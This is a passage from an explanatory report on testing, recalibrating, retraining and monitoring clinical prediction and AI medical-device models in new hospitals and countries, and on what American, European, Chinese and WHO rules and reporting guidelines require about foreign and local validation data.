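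Recalibration cannot restore lost discrimination. If b is positive, it leaves patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The British Covid-19 model had an AUROC of 0.515 in Hanoi. Recalibrating it would only have moved nearly every patient's predicted risk towards the hospital's average of 65%, making the predictions well calibrated but useless for choosing whom to isolate.

If staff use the score only to decide whom to test, changing the threshold has the same effect as recalibrating the score. The hospital collects the scores of confirmed cases and picks a threshold that flags enough of them. With 50 cases, it could use the fifth-lowest score, which flags 46 of the 50. In 95% of such studies, the true sensitivity of this threshold would be between about 81% and 97%. With 200 cases and the twentieth-lowest score, the range would be about 86% to 94%. The hospital also needs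 scores from people without the disease to estimate how many false alarms the new threshold would cause.

### Retraining on local data

Retraining can improve the AUROC by changing how a model ranks patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that adjusting the intercept or slope works poorly when the effects of the inputs differ between populations. Researchers may then have to re-estimate each effect.

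Local estimates can be very unreliable. When Debray and colleagues refitted the clot model in group 2, the coefficient for use of the contraceptive pill changed from 0.76 to −7.02, with a standard error of 58.6, because almost nobody in that group took it. A hospital that used the refitted model would calculate a meaningless risk for a patient on the pill. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, found simple updates preferable to extensive ones. They advised making larger revisions only when the local sample is relatively large, and pulling the new coefficients towards the recalibrated old ones.

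A hospital can use statistical tests to decide how much of a model to update. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* applied a closed testing procedure to a French and an American model of death after heart valve replacement, using Dutch records. The procedure selects between leaving the model alone, changing the intercept, changing the intercept and slope, and re-estimating every coefficient. It re-estimates every coefficient only if there is enough evidence that the coefficients differ. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, however, neither this procedure nor routine refitting ever did better than recalibration, and both often needed much more data to match it.

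### How many local patients each repair needs

Recalibrating a model on a small local sample can make its predictions worse. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. In one scenario, 10% of patients had the outcome and TabPFN's predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the intercept and slope on 100 local patients raised the error to 3.5 points. With 500 local patients, recalibration kept the error about the same or slightly reduced it. On real clinical data, where the outcome's frequency differed in the new population, recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected the predictions.

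A sample of 100 patients at a 10% rate includes only about ten cases. Even if a hospital changes only the intercept, chance alone could lead the model to estimate a patient's true 20% risk as anywhere between 12% and 32%. With 500 patients and 50 cases, the range narrows to between 16% and 25%. Recalibration also made predictions worse when there was little to correct. For three of the four types of model that Ebrahim trained on 3,000 patients, recalibrating on 500 raised the average error by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

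| Repair | Local data | Can the AUROC improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for prevalence | The local prevalence | No |
| Refit the intercept and slope | About 500 patients, if 10% have the outcome | No |
| Move the threshold | About 140 ill patients for a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | No |
| Re-estimate 10 coefficients for newborn deaths | 323 to 341 patients, with 31 or 32 deaths | Yes |
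| Re-estimate 19 coefficients for diabetic eye disease | 1,810 patients, with 293 cases | Yes |

The last two rows come from calculations in *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings* and *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss*. The newborn models needed far fewer cases because they had fewer inputs, and those inputs predicted the outcome much better. These minimum sample sizes limit overfitting but do not guarantee that a refitted model will outperform the original. The newborn study had records of more than 6,000 deaths for each model.

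Checking whether a correction worked can require more patients than making it. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, calculated that detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.73 takes 81 to 106 cases. *External validation of clinical prediction models* estimates that measuring a calibration slope precisely takes 2,141 patients, including 471 cases, in one scenario. Few district hospitals could collect that many, so a hospital that recalibrates a model will often have only a rough idea of how well the correction worked.

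The minimum is harder to calculate for neural networks. A few extra slides helped several of the tumour models described earlier, while local records recovered only part of the accuracy that the British Covid-19 model lost in Ho Chi Minh City. Another option is to train a simpler model from scratch on local data. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care, simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex models trained elsewhere. But intensive care units record a lot of data on each patient, so this option is less likely to work for a rural clinic.

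### Silent running and monitoring

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) recommend testing a model on a hospital's old records, if it has them, and then running it with the scores hidden from staff. The hospital can later compare the scores with patients' diagnoses and use the same data to adjust the model.

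Silent running protects patients from bad advice, but it can take a long time. If a clinic sees 30 eligible patients a day and 2% have the disease, collecting 139 ill patients takes about 230 working days. Doctors also test only patients they suspect have the disease, so some ill patients never get a diagnosis and the researchers may count them as healthy.

A model's performance can decline after a successful start. Van Calster and colleagues describe models that predict kidney injury in hospital, built on American veterans' records from 2003. Their AUROC stayed at about 0.75 until 2012, but, like EuroSCORE, they increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A hospital therefore has to monitor calibration as well as AUROC. In the study of updating strategies, every kind of regular update improved overall performance compared with leaving the model unchanged.

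Some changes can be detected without diagnoses. Recalls jumped after the software upgrade in the British breast screening programme, and a daily count of flagged patients would reveal a jump like that within days. A fall in sensitivity takes longer to notice because measuring it requires confirmed cases.

Van Calster and colleagues also point out that a model of future risk is harder to monitor when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of death, doctors treat them because of it, and 15% die. The model appears to overestimate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates it on these results, the model will give similar patients a 15% risk, and if the threshold for treatment is 20%, doctors will stop treating them. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment because of the model's prediction and account for that treatment when updating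 the model.

### Whether a model should work everywhere

If hospitals have to test and adjust every model anyway, broad generalisability may be the wrong goal. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) imagine a large hospital that builds a system to identify patients at risk of a contagious bowel infection. The system prevents outbreaks there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because it learned patterns that exist only under the large hospital's programme to control antibiotic use, which the rural hospital lacks. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the large hospital to stop using it. They argue that insisting on universal rules often produces systems that are mediocre at many hospitals instead of good at one.

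Youssef and colleagues go further, proposing to replace external validation with local tests before each deployment and at regular intervals afterwards. They argue that a model predicting which patients will return to hospital should not be expected to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much. They also cite a widely used American sepsis model whose developer, after criticism of its results in hospitals, said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. Nigam Shah, a co-author, had earlier proposed sharing methods for building useful local models, according to Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022).

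The argument is strongest for models that learn from doctors' behaviour. In intensive care, many deaths follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model of mortality partly predicts what doctors and families will decide. The argument is weaker for a model that detects bleeding in retinal photographs. Futoma and colleagues accept that broad generalisability may be feasible there, and Shah says models based only on biology should work the same for everyone. The model from Singapore that kept its accuracy in Zambia fits this view.

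Van Calster and colleagues agree that nobody can declare a model valid once and for all, since even good results in dozens of places would not guarantee success in the next one. But they propose a different remedy, which is more validation across many places as well as a local study before each hospital starts using the model. Futoma and colleagues also say that multicentre data from the target populations are the only way to establish whether a model generalises to a new institution.

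Sperrin and colleagues ask researchers to name the intended population first and then find data that match it. Their example is a model, built in Manchester, that identifies heart attacks among patients with chest pain. Tests at other Manchester hospitals are useful if doctors there will use the model. A test in Australia and New Zealand is little help to Manchester but very valuable to a hospital in Sydney. On this view, a model may need no external validation if its development data are plentiful and already represent the intended patients. They also see a drawback to adjusting models locally, because someone has to track and maintain many slightly different versions.

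Much of the disagreement arises because local and multi-country evidence support different decisions. A hospital can use a local test to check whether the product it already has is working, but comparing products this way would mean installing and testing each one. The 12 tuberculosis products in the South African comparison differed widely in accuracy, and a clinic that tested only its own purchase would not know that better ones existed. Evidence from several countries before sale also uncovers common faults, such as reliance on hospital markings, before patients are exposed to them. If hospitals relied only on their own tests, the first patients in each one would bear the risk of faults already found elsewhere.

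Futoma and colleagues note that vendors gain financially from claims of broad applicability, because selling one product to every hospital spreads the development costs. Two good results abroad before the sale can then serve as an excuse not to test locally. Requiring both pre-sale evidence and local testing avoids this, but someone has to pay for the local tests.

### Hospitals that cannot test a model alone

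A district hospital with 20 confirmed cases of a disease each year would need seven years to collect 139, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the software. Many such hospitals also lack digital records or the confirmatory test. Mitchell, Dee and Celi warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that the repeated absence of data from such regions may perpetuate global health inequity. Celi also co-wrote the 2020 article against broad generalisability, so it is possible to support local validation and still recognise this problem.

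For a hospital that cannot run its own study, Sperrin and colleagues recommend using results from the most similar place available, describing the differences (which they call the "validation gap"), stating the assumptions needed to apply the results, and reweighting the patients where possible. This works best if the similar place is another district hospital in the region, so it depends on someone having paid for a study there.

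More recently, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presented an international collaboration on trials that evaluate AI where staff will use it. Hospitals can also combine test results without sharing patient records. Each hospital runs the same model on its own patients and reports only four counts for each threshold: ill patients flagged, ill patients missed, healthy patients flagged and healthy patients cleared. A coordinating centre adds up the counts.

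Twenty district hospitals with 20 cases each a year would have 400 between them. If patients within a hospital are as alike as in the earlier sample-size example, 400 cases are enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about four percentage points. Each hospital's own result would still be imprecise, but it could reveal a serious failure. If the true sensitivity were 90%, the model would detect 14 or fewer of a hospital's 20 cases only about 1% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to stop using the model and look for the cause.

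Sharing counts protects patients' privacy but does not supply missing diagnoses. A hospital that tests only the patients the model flags cannot count the cases the model missed, and pooling its figures with those of 19 similar hospitals will not reveal them. The cheapest remedy may be for a national programme to pay for confirmatory tests in a random sample of unflagged patients at each hospital, so that hospitals need not run full studies of their own.

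## What regulators and reporting guidelines require

Many hospitals cannot test a model on enough of their own patients, so they depend on the evidence that regulators require before a company can sell it. American and European regulators ask whether a company's data suit the device's intended patients, but each asks only about patients in its own territory. Some of the most specific wording is still in draft or not yet in force.

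### Foreign data in American rules

Companies usually take one of two routes through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

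The rule on foreign data, 21 CFR 814.15, applies to premarket approval. It allows the FDA to approve a device on foreign clinical data alone if three conditions hold (text reproduced by FindLaw and in CustomsMobile's *Research conducted outside the United States*). The data must be "applicable to the U.S. population and U.S. medical practice", the investigators must have recognised competence, and the FDA must be able to accept the data as valid, after an inspection if it thinks one necessary.

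The first condition covers both patients and medical practice. A trial of colonoscopy software in Shanghai might meet the patient requirement if adenomas were about as common in its patients as in American ones, but fail the practice requirement if American doctors already found far more adenomas without software than doctors in Shanghai did. The rule does not define "applicable", set a minimum number of American patients or mention ethnicity, so the FDA decides case by case.

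On the 510(k) route, the FDA mainly compares a new device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. If one company won clearance for mammography software using images from three hospitals that all had the same make of machine, a second company could seek clearance by showing that its software does as well on a similar set of images. Neither company would have to show that its software improved outcomes for women, and the second product could be cleared on data as narrow as the first's. The FDA can still ask for clinical data on this route, and it has separate guidance on testing software that marks findings on radiology images.

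In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers both routes and is much more specific. It recommends that companies describe the patients in their test data by disease severity, age, sex, race and ethnicity, describe the equipment and sites that supplied the data, and analyse results by subgroup. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA generally considers a single site insufficient and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

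In its draft, the FDA warns that training on foreign data may bias a model if patients or medical practice abroad differ from those in the United States, and that validating on foreign data may hide poor performance on American patients. A company that validates with foreign data should therefore explain how those patients compare with Americans in demographics and in the prevalence, presentation and progression of the disease, and how medical practice compares. The FDA adds that AI devices may need a higher proportion of American data than other devices, but gives no figure.

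Three American sites can differ greatly, as the pneumonia rates in three hospital systems showed. But results from three sites are too few to predict performance at a fourth, just as three countries were too few in the anaemia example.

The guidance is still a draft, and its recommendations will not bind companies even when it is final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finishing the guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

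### Diversity action plans

A 2022 law requires companies to write diversity action plans for late-stage drug trials and studies of certain devices. The plans must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and may also cover geographic location and socioeconomic status, according to RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*.

The duty has not yet begun, because it applies only to studies that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, according to the law firm Goodwin (2024). The FDA published a draft in June 2024, and AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* gives 26 June 2025 as the legal deadline for the final version. Early in 2025, after a presidential order against diversity programmes, the FDA took the draft off its website. It did not formally withdraw the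 draft, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*, and Congress's instruction to issue guidance still stood.

A court later ordered the government to restore the page. In August 2026 the FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) was online again, still marked as a draft. If the FDA finalised it on 1 January 2027, only studies that began enrolling in July or later would need a plan.

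Even if they were in force, the plans would do little for patients outside the United States. Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment* reports that the goals cover a company's worldwide research programme but that companies should base them on US population data. A company could therefore apparently meet a goal for Asian participants by enrolling patients in Seoul, whose health system differs from the one Asian Americans use. The FDA also told the publication that it would not run statistical tests on the subgroups, so the plans would widen enrolment without establishing that a device works equally well in each group.

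### The European Union's rules on data and place

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a rule about geography. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used. Under Article 10(4), the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where it will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. The Act's explanatory recital 67, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions racial and ethnic groups among those whom biased data could harm.

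Under Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act, a company that trained tuberculosis software in Viet Nam and wants to sell it in Romania would have to consider how Romanian patients and clinics differ. According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, authorities presume that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting.

Neither article defines a geographical setting, which could mean the whole EU, one country, or district clinics as opposed to university hospitals. These readings would require very different data. Both articles concern the data and do not set a minimum accuracy for each place. The closest requirement is in Article 13, under which the instructions for use must give the system's performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate".

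The rules for medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act first provided. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made that change and several others that matter here:

- A system already on the EU market before the date is exempt unless its developer significantly changes the design. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
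- The Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 10, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify when.
- Hospitals that use high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Developers of these systems already had this permission.

Under the exemption, a company that retrains an old model on Romanian data may have to meet the full rules, whereas one that leaves the model alone may not. The permission to use ethnicity data could be more helpful, since none of the European trials among the 86 that Han and colleagues reviewed reported race or ethnicity. It has strict conditions, including that no other data would serve and that the user deletes the data once the bias is corrected. The regulation also states that the permission does not oblige hospitals to look for bias.

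Until 2028, the main European law for these products is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Under this law, a company's plan for a clinical investigation must describe how well the participants represent the target population, and the investigation must take place in conditions representative of normal use. A company that relies on data from an equivalent device must show that the populations are similar in age, anatomy and physiology. These provisions do not mention country or ethnicity, and they do not prevent a company from using foreign data if it can justify using them.

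MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, wants AI requirements written into the device laws to avoid overlapping duties. That could save companies work without weakening protection, but only if the device laws included a requirement as specific as Article 10(4).

### China and the World Health Organization

In a 2018 guideline on foreign trial data, China's device regulator asks companies to consider how the trial's patients differ from Chinese patients and how conditions in the foreign hospitals differ from those in China. The guideline resembles the American rule and has a similar effect, since a company with only American data has to argue that those data apply in China. Japan's health ministry applies the same reasoning to medicines.

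The World Health Organization cannot approve or ban devices, but many smaller regulators look to its advice. Its *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends that developers document the size, setting and demographic make-up of their training data, and validate the system on independent data that represent the population and setting where staff will use it. Of all these texts, it comes closest to recommending a test in the target population, but no company has to follow it. WHO's tuberculosis guideline is more practical because it tells programmes to calibrate each product's threshold locally.

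### The evidence behind cleared devices

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed for trials and publications on every AI device that the US FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
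| Peer-reviewed publications | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

About one device in 40 had a registered prospective trial, and about one in 450 had a study of patient outcomes. Most of the studies (62%) were observational. Lunde also describes small groups of similar patients, few subgroup analyses and frequent exclusion of vulnerable people. A foreign hospital would need these studies to judge whether a result applies to its own patients.

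The counts are probably too low. A trial may use a research name instead of the product's trade name, and a search of ClinicalTrials.gov misses trials registered only in other registries, such as China's. Medtronic's colonoscopy software alone has had randomised trials in Italy, France, Spain and the United States. But even if five times as many devices had a registered trial, seven in eight would still have none.

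A device without a registered trial may still have evidence behind it. Companies commonly support a clearance with a study of accuracy on stored images, which they do not have to register as a trial. Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths or readmissions. For software that measures the volume of a tumour, agreement with expert measurements may be enough. The lack of a trial matters most for devices that change who receives treatment, because their benefit depends on local care and cannot be measured on stored images.

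Lunde attributes the lack of trials to the predicate system, weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. The first two reinforce each other, because if a company can sell its product after an accuracy study, a trial adds cost, delay and the risk of a disappointing result.

### Relying on another country's clearance

Many countries' regulators have few staff and no AI specialists. They can use reliance, which means giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment while remaining responsible for their own decision. India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 allow one form of it. If an authority in the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan or Australia has certified that a device is legally on sale there, an importer can obtain a licence without a clinical investigation in India. Lunde describes FDA clearance as a gateway to worldwide use and objects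 to poorer countries receiving tools that nobody has validated locally.

One argument for reliance is that separate national studies would need too many participants. At 2% prevalence, a study that needs 139 ill patients has to enrol about 6,950 people. If each of Africa's 54 countries required its own study, a company would have to enrol about 375,000 people to sell one product across the continent, and most companies would not apply. Patients would wait longer for tools that might help them, especially where no specialist is available. Some of what a foreign regulator checks also applies everywhere, such as whether the software crashes, protects patient data or does what its manual describes.

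Accuracy does not transfer in the same way. At the threshold where the tuberculosis product CAD4TB found 90% of cases in Bangladesh, it would have missed more than a third of those in South Africa. A South African regulator that accepted the Bangladeshi result would therefore have approved an unsuitable threshold. FDA clearance may be an especially weak guide for other countries, because the more closely a company follows the draft advice to use American data, the less its study shows about patients elsewhere.

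The FDA lets companies file a plan of future changes to a model and, once it has authorised the plan, make those changes without a new application. A country that relied on the original clearance could later receive a version that none of the published studies tested. A clinic abroad also cannot calibrate a model's threshold, however good its local data are, unless the company made the threshold adjustable.

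A country can rely on a foreign regulator for engineering and still require evidence on accuracy. Several countries could share a bank of stored X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and require every company to test its product on them before sale. Qin and colleagues tested 12 tuberculosis products in this way with X-rays from only 774 people. Regulators could also make a licence conditional on an adjustable threshold and a report on local performance after the first year. Small regulators would still need someone to pay for the diagnoses, and a shared bank from Kenya and Uganda would be a poor test for Senegal if Senegalese clinics used different machines.

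### What reporting guidelines ask for

Regulators decide what evidence a company must submit, but the public cannot see most of it. Doctors abroad usually rely on journal articles instead. Reporting guidelines list what those articles should contain, but they do not control which patients researchers enrol. Three of these guidelines concern where patients come from.

| Guideline | Applies to | Site and setting | Ethnicity and other groups |
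|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI | Where researchers collected the data, and how the AI fitted into the setting | A table of patients' demographic characteristics, with no item naming ethnicity |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that build or test prediction models | Type of care, and the number and location of centres | Patients' demographics, and performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals |
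| STANDING Together (2024) | Health datasets and their use in AI | Where the data came from and who may be missing | How staff recorded categories such as ethnicity, and performance in groups at risk of harm |

CONSORT-AI extends an older checklist for all randomised trials, which already asks for locations and demographic characteristics. STANDING Together addresses a problem that arises earlier, when a hospital releases a dataset without explaining its ethnic categories and developers elsewhere combine it with data that use different categories.

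The best evidence on whether researchers follow these guidelines is for CONSORT-AI, the oldest. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Ng and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials published after the guideline appeared. The median trial reported 90% of the guideline's items, and the middle half of trials ranged from 77% to 94%. Only 10 of the 65 trials reported using the guideline, and only 3 of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it, so most researchers who met the items were probably following normal practice for trials.

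A trial report can score highly without mentioning ethnicity, because no item explicitly requires it. Researchers most often left out items that also matter for use abroad, including the algorithm's version, whether others can obtain the AI system or its code, and a reference to the trial's protocol. Without the version, a hospital cannot tell whether a trial tested the product now on sale. Other teams need the system or its code to test it independently in another country.

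TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together appeared in 2024, too late to influence most of the studies that hospitals must now rely on. If journals treat them as they treated CONSORT-AI, few will require them. Reporting guidelines also cannot help when a device has no published article, and Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of the 1,357 devices.

### Results for each country

None of these American, European or WHO texts requires a company to publish its results country by country. The American rule on foreign data requires a judgement that the data apply in the United States. The AI Act regulates the data that developers use and requires performance figures for groups of people only when appropriate. TRIPOD+AI calls for researchers to report differences between hospitals or countries only if they examined them. For medicines, by contrast, regulators in the EU, the United States and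 Japan have adopted the international E17 guideline on multi-regional trials, which calls for companies to plan in advance how they will compare regions.

The FDA's draft comes closest for devices. It asks companies to identify each site, includes sites among the characteristics to describe, and recommends analyses by relevant characteristics. A company that followed it would probably have figures for each site, which it could combine by country. But the recommendation covers what the company submits to the FDA, not what it tells buyers abroad.

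An overall figure can hide much worse performance in one country. Suppose a company tests a system on 330 people with a disease and the system detects it in 297 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. It might have detected 277 of 300 cases in the United States and Germany (92%) but only 20 of 30 in Brazil (67%). With so few Brazilian patients, the true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. Even the top of that range is below the advertised 90%, which would be reason enough for a hospital in Brazil to test the system before using it. Publishing the Brazilian figures would take the company almost no extra work, because it must already have counted those patients to calculate the total.
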